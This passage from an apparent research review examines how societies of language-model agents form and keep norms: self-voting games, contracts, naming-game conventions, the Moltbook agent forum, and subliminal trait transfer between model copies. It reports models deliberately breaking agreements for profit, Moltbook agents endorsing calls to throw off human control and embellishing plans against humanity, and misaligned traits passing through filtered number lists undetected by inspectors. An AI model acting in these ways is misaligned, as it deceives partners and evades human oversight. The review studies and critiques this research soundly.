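In other experiments, models write rules but don't face the consequences. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed rules for dilemmas about AI regulation, justified them and voted, and the agent whose proposal won received ten points. In groups of five copies of one model, agents often voted for themselves, 87 per cent of the time with Llama 2 and 74 per cent with Qwen3. In groups of ten different models, the rates ranged from 3 to 44 per cent. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity makes agents less self-centred, but the groups also differed in size, and an agent voting at random would choose itself twice as often in a group of five as in a group of ten. The points also rewarded self-promotion, so the game was more like a contest than a search for rules everybody could accept.

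Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 constitutional conventions for an imaginary community of AI agents. As in MATRIX, one model played every character, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and in some sessions a would-be tyrant. All 40 conventions prohibited "digital slavery", and most protected agents from arbitrary termination and banned deceptive designs. The characters in each session shared a single set of training data, which may explain this agreement. Ricaud and Galushko found that most clauses recombined human law with technical vocabulary. For example, the privacy of the home became encrypted storage to which only the agent holds the key. The agents also mentioned a right to modify themselves several times, but they treated it much like a human's right to learn and did not work out what else it might involve.

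### Do models keep the agreements they make?

A contract is a small rule that two parties make for themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) paired copies of a model on a board of red and blue squares. A player must give up a chip of the matching colour to cross a square, and each player starts with plenty of one colour and none of the other. On some boards, neither can reach the goal without the other's help. Before moving, the two can negotiate a contract about who will supply the chips for which squares. The game then enforces the contract, so the players can't choose whether to keep to it. Such contracts could produce better cooperation than ordinary trading. The players wrote the terms themselves, whereas the negotiators trained on Collective Agency could not write their own ideal.

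Models often broke their contracts when keeping them was optional. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated as customers or suppliers and then decided whether to do what they had agreed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made good profits as suppliers by breaking their agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. Models defaulted just as readily on easy contracts, so the difficulty of the terms does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the suppliers' as deliberate. Agreeing to a rule therefore did not make the models treat it as binding, at least when breaking it was profitable.

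Groups can also enforce norms themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents who shared a resource propose a norm in their own words and vote on it. Each agent could then decide whether another had broken the norm and give up some of its own payoff to punish them. This is closer to what the older marble players did. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from successful peers can lead various models to cooperate, though some sustain cooperation better than others.

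It is unclear whether such cooperation would outlast the punishment. When Gupta and colleagues first checked their setup with simple programmed agents instead of language models, cooperation faded once punishment stopped. *PAVE* (2026) reviews several experiments in which language models choose leaders or decide whether to have sanctions, and notes that none withdrew enforcement partway through to see whether the agents would return to following the rules.

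## What happens to norms when models interact without outside correction

Some norms persist without punishment. When everyone in a country drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right risks a crash. Such a norm is a *convention*, a norm for which any of several options would work as long as everyone chooses the same one. Conventions are probably the easiest norms for a group of models to form on its own.

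### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had models play the *naming game*, which researchers had previously tried with people. Most of the groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The game goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random and gives each the same ten letters in a random order.
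2. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
4. Both agents record the choices and the result, but they can remember only their last five games.

The prompt describes only a game with one partner, so an agent has no reason to consider what the other 22 are doing. Yet each group settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of play across the group, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed, and so did Llama 3 groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

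In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent reused its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure. A letter that becomes slightly more common by chance therefore matches more often, and more agents switch to it. This did not require goodwill, since some agents treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to make it lose points.

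### A preference that no single agent has

Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter is better than another and even when individual agents had no favourite. The table shows the results for the letters M and Q. The last two columns come from a later test with *committed* agents, which used the rival letter whatever their partners did.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
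|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

A single Llama 3 agent picked M slightly less often than Q on its first turn, but all 40 groups settled on M. The evidence of bias is weaker for Claude. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

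The bias comes from how agents react to their past interactions. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, plays M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would play Q equally often, but the Llama agent does so only 45.1 per cent of the time. Such histories arise only when agents interact, so nobody could find the bias by asking one agent for its favourite letter. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training developed a similar bias even sooner, so instruction training was not the cause. The groups that Keshmirian and colleagues tested on moral dilemmas also differed from single copies.

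The experiment used committed agents to test whether a group would keep a settled convention when its members changed. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent, for Llama 3 groups that had settled on Q, to 67 per cent, a majority, for Llama 2 groups that had settled on M. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q as their convention abandoned it without any committed agents.

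These thresholds are rough because they come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. But they differ enough to show that near-universal agreement on a norm is a poor guide to how easily it can be overturned. A single newcomer that sticks to an alternative can overturn one convention, while another convention survives until most of the group rejects it.

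A firm convention can also be bad. Points in the naming game depended only on matching, so the agents would have had just as much reason to stick to a harmful practice, such as never reporting each other's mistakes. Ashery and colleagues used letters, which are harmless, and suggest that later experiments try norms about gender or race. Their agents also could not discuss the choice or give reasons for it. Nobody imposed the convention on them, but it was more like a habit than the agreements Piaget's older marble players made.

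### Flattery and a lobster religion

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and wakes it at intervals. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the latest posts and perhaps commenting on one or writing its own.

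*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats Moltbook as a closed society and collects cases in which agents failed to correct each other. An account called WinWard urged AI systems to throw off human control, and other agents praised the post and called on more to join. Another agent announced a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and their moulting, and others said they had joined and began writing its scriptures. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, nobody objected, and some agents added details while calling the discussion hypothetical. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly complimenting the author on an "insightful architecture".

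Wang and colleagues explain these cases by an analogy with thermodynamics. They argue that contradicting another agent takes more effort than going along with it, so a group without human feedback drifts towards agreement. This drift resembles the conformity seen in debates between models, but a few selected cases cannot show how common it was on Moltbook.

Some of the cases can also be interpreted more charitably. A religion about lobsters is a joke, and agents that play along are not necessarily deluded. Another case, which Wang and colleagues class as collusion, is also a fairly good example of agents correcting each other. An agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and the agents that replied joined in the banter but also warned others not to use the key and advised replacing it immediately.

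### Did the agents correct each other?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for agents correcting one another in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They used a list of words such as "run", "should" and "how to" to identify posts that might prompt other agents to act, and found that 18.4 per cent of posts qualified. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Such comments were more common under posts that might prompt action than under other posts. Overall, agreement was more common than correction, and most comments contained neither.

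This is evidence that some agents warned others, but a keyword count can mistake other comments for warnings. An agent that calls a cryptocurrency "risky" may be discussing the market rather than reprimanding another agent. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning.

A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), found that the agents hardly interacted. It examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. More than 91 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. About 65 per cent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and the posts in a community named after chess were about other subjects.

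Their software classed only 0.01 per cent of the relations between messages as conflicts. This does not necessarily contradict Manik and Wang, since an agent can warn the owner of a leaked key without disputing anything in the post. But it suggests that the agents seldom argued, and studies of children found that arguing is one of the more useful things peers do for each other.

Other studies disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced their communities' norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to feedback or to each other. Part of the disagreement may arise because agents that run on similar models and follow the same checklist can behave alike without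 learning from each other.

### Who was steering?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that acts when its owner feels like it should not. Li measured this for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

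Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take half an hour, scores about 0.1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. By this measure, 15.3 per cent were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of six widely reported phenomena, including Crustafarianism and the claims to consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous account.

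The 54.8 per cent figure may be too high, because agents can post irregularly without prompting. During the period Li studied, Moltbook was offline for 44 hours after a security breach, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site later shortened the time between check-ins from several hours to 30 minutes. Either event would disturb the timing of a fully automatic agent.

Li also reports the results of the main check on the method inconsistently. After the breach, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li writes in one passage that irregular accounts returned first, as the theory predicts, but in another that regular agents resumed before the humans re-engaged, supposedly because they did not need reconnecting.

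Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Journalists found that the site's exposed database let people post directly as any agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments Li counted, and posted nearly all of those comments on a single day. One of the four was WinWard, the account in Wang and colleagues' example of flattery. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A person probably ran the four accounts with a script, although ordinary agents may have written the replies that praised WinWard's post.

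The site's owners steered the agents too. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction file with what the agents did next. When the rules limited new accounts, average first-day activity per new agent fell by 88 per cent. When the file banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, such posts fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, partly because agents were posting less of everything. Advice such as upvoting good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist.

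Moltbook can show how agents treat each other's posts, but it does not test what happens when models learn only from one another. People could intervene at every level, and posting there did not change the parameters of the models behind the agents. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents also kept no lasting memory between sessions.

### Why a closed loop cannot learn more about human values

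Wang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that does not depend on Moltbook. They claim that if a society of models continually trains on its own output in complete isolation, its safety must decline at some point.

They represent human values as an ideal distribution, which gives the probability that each possible text would have if models wrote exactly as people want. A society starts with some information about this ideal because people trained its first members. In each round, the models train only on text they generate themselves, so everything the next generation knows about human values must come from the present one.

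A standard result called the *data-processing inequality* then applies:

information about human values in the next generation ≤ information about human values in this one

For example, suppose the models have to learn whether people want them to keep a certain kind of secret, and that yes and no are equally likely at first. A first generation that is right 90 per cent of the time has about 0.53 bits of information about the answer, where 1 bit would mean certainty. If the second generation copies the first one's answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, it is right 82 per cent of the time and has 0.32 bits. If it copies perfectly, it still has 0.53 bits, but it can't have more, however long the models interact, because they get no new information from people.

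This part of the argument is sound, but the inequality only sets an upper limit on a society's information about human values, and it allows that information to stay the same forever. Having the information is also different from behaving well. A society that always did the exact opposite of what people wanted would have complete information about their values. A society could also get better at applying its information without gaining any more, just as somebody can work out what a promise commits them to without asking again.

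### Why it might forget

To show that safety declines, Wang and colleagues add an argument about sampling. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it does not appear in N samples is:

chance of absence = (1 − p)^N

A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000, such as refusing a very unusual request, is absent from 1,000 samples about 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 samples, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 22,000. A larger sample therefore helps preserve the behaviour, though even rarer ones will still be missing.

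A learner that simply counted examples would give a behaviour missing from the sample a probability of zero, and the behaviour would never come back. Language models generalise, so practice in refusing to help with burglary may preserve the refusal to help with arson. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that if neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour's probability falls on average by at least a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term.

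The conclusion depends on this assumption, which they do not derive from anything more basic. The assumption is plausible, since Brennan and colleagues' mathematical learner with limited memory also lost norms that its environment had stopped rewarding. But only experiments can show how fast a language model forgets and which of its norms have enough similar neighbours to survive.

Rare bad behaviour can go missing from a sample too, and by the same assumption it would fade as well. The argument therefore predicts that a closed society will become narrower, which need not mean more harmful. Wang and colleagues count both as a loss of safety because of how they measure it:

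divergence = Σ ideal(z) × log(ideal(z) / society(z))

The sum runs over all possible texts z, where ideal(z) is the probability of z under human values and society(z) is its probability in the society. Suppose a question has two good answers, and people would want each half of the time. One society gives the first answer 99 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Its divergence is about 1.61, using natural logarithms. Another society gives each good answer 45 per cent of the time and a harmful answer the remaining 10 per cent. Its divergence is about 0.11. By this measure, the society that sometimes gives a harmful answer is much closer to human values than the one that gives only good answers but nearly always the same one.

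Wang and colleagues distinguish between the route in which probability leaks to unsafe texts and the one in which the society collapses into a small part of the safe ones. Most people would worry far more about the first, but the proof doesn't show that it is more likely. The paper's subtitle describes safety as "always vanishing", while its formal conclusion is that isolated systems typically move in that direction.

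### Twenty rounds without correction

Wang and colleagues then ran two small systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open model. In the first, one agent set questions and another answered them, and both trained by reinforcement learning on each other's feedback. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory for later use. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers used 50 harmful requests to measure how well the agents resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers. They also tested the agents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

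With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the system with memory, resistance to harmful requests weakened more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents passed on each other's mistakes in their summaries.

The theory predicts this decline, but so do several other explanations. Wang and colleagues describe no control run, such as the same 20 rounds with a person correcting the agents, or the same amount of training on questions written by people. Any further training that ignores safety might have weakened it. Norms can also deteriorate without isolation, since competitive training made El and Zou's models less honest even though an audience judged every message. The agents were already at 3.6 in the first measurement, so the attacks were working fairly well before the recorded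 decline.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows why a control matters. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 232,000 Moltbook posts and, as a control, trained other copies on an equally large sample from Reddit. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model picked the one true answer.

| Strength of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
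| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

A model's truthfulness halved after it was trained on agents' writing, but it fell about as much after training on Reddit posts, so the result gives little reason to blame agents' writing in particular. The fall in truthfulness in Wang and colleagues' systems could likewise have come from the additional training rather than from the lack of human contact.

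Neither of their systems quite matches the theory, either. The proof concerns models that learn to imitate a sample of their own text, but one system learned from rewards and the other relied on a memory. For further training, the fourth test of a norm's robustness, the experiment is best taken as a small piece of evidence that a norm nobody maintains can weaken within 20 rounds.

### Bringing correction back

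Wang and colleagues suggest four kinds of remedy:

- An outside checker removes unsafe or false material before the agents train on it. The checker can be a set of fixed rules or a person who reviews a sample.
- The developers regularly compare the society with the original model, and return it to an earlier version if it has moved too far.
- The agents' output becomes more varied, either because the developers increase the randomness with which models choose words or because they add some real-world data.
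- The agents forget part of what they have learned, ideally the false or unsafe part.

Most of these measures end the isolation. A human reviewer and fresh data bring in outside information, and a program that deletes unsafe memories needs a standard of safety from outside the system. More randomness leaves the models isolated and makes both good and bad rare behaviour more likely to appear in the sample.

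The second remedy is the most interesting for the theory because a frozen copy of the original model cannot forget anything. A society that keeps consulting one need not lose any of its initial information about human values. However, the copy adds no new information, and any mistakes in the original remain. Kuba and colleagues stabilised their training in a similar way, with grades from an untrained copy of the model. A closed society might therefore preserve its norms fairly well by always including the original model's judgments in its decisions, although this would make the norms harder to change.

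Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, favor correcting agents through outside rules and enforcement instead of through training. They argue that agents which behave well alone can drift into bad arrangements together, and cite experiments in which models acting as sellers divided up a market without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. They propose a *governance graph*, which formally describes who may do what, what others can observe, the penalties for violations and how evidence is recorded. Monitors and sanctions would then make following the rules the most profitable choice.

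This fits Ashery and colleagues' finding that groups can have preferences that single agents lack. It would also make the norm depend on continued outside enforcement.

### Traits that pass between copies unnoticed

A checker can remove only what it recognises. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that models can pass on traits through text that has no visible connection with them, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

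1. Researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says cats more often than it did before.

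A liking for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites later studies in which a teacher passed on misaligned behaviour as well.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as copies of the same model, with the same parameters. Training the student to produce number lists more like the teacher's also tends to move its parameters in the direction the teacher's had moved, so the student can acquire the rest of the teacher's behaviour too.

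Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the prompt. In one of their tests, 50.4 per cent of a student's answers mentioned wolves when its prompt included the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent for a model with no such training. The effect also appeared only when the researchers trained a small add-on to the model, not when they adjusted all its parameters.

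Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did obtain the effect by adjusting all the parameters, though in a far smaller model. They also varied what the teacher and student shared. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the median gain in those cases.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain in the animal's probability |
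|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. In some of the models, most of the effect survived when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, so it depended mainly on how often each number appeared rather than on the order.

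Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, turned the experiment into something like a closed loop. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists the teacher generated. They trained another copy on that student's lists, and so on for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in its answers about animals, and the teachers always did. The first students mentioned them in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent.

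After the first step, the preference shrank by only about a tenth per generation on average, although nobody reinforced it and no words passed between the models. The decline may be slower than usual, because the researchers chose two of their three teachers for producing many lists that passed the filter. Each generation also started from the original model, so the result does not show how quickly a model that keeps training would lose a trait.

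When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation of models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers. An inspector who tested the models only without those instructions would have passed them.

Copies of one model are not independent peers. When several of them agree on a norm, they may only be repeating what they have in common, and when one trains on another's output, it may pick up more than the arguments in it. Pang and colleagues trained their model on scenes it had written itself, and such transfer is strongest in that arrangement. Liu and colleagues kept Alpaca's base model out of their simulated society for a different reason, but the choice probably gave some protection against this transfer. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary prose carried preferences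 from one family of models to another even after filtering, so the protection would not have been complete.

A model that absorbs a preference from a list of numbers has no opportunity to object to it, because the preference is never stated. The children Piaget studied could argue about a rule, since somebody had to state it before they could adopt it.
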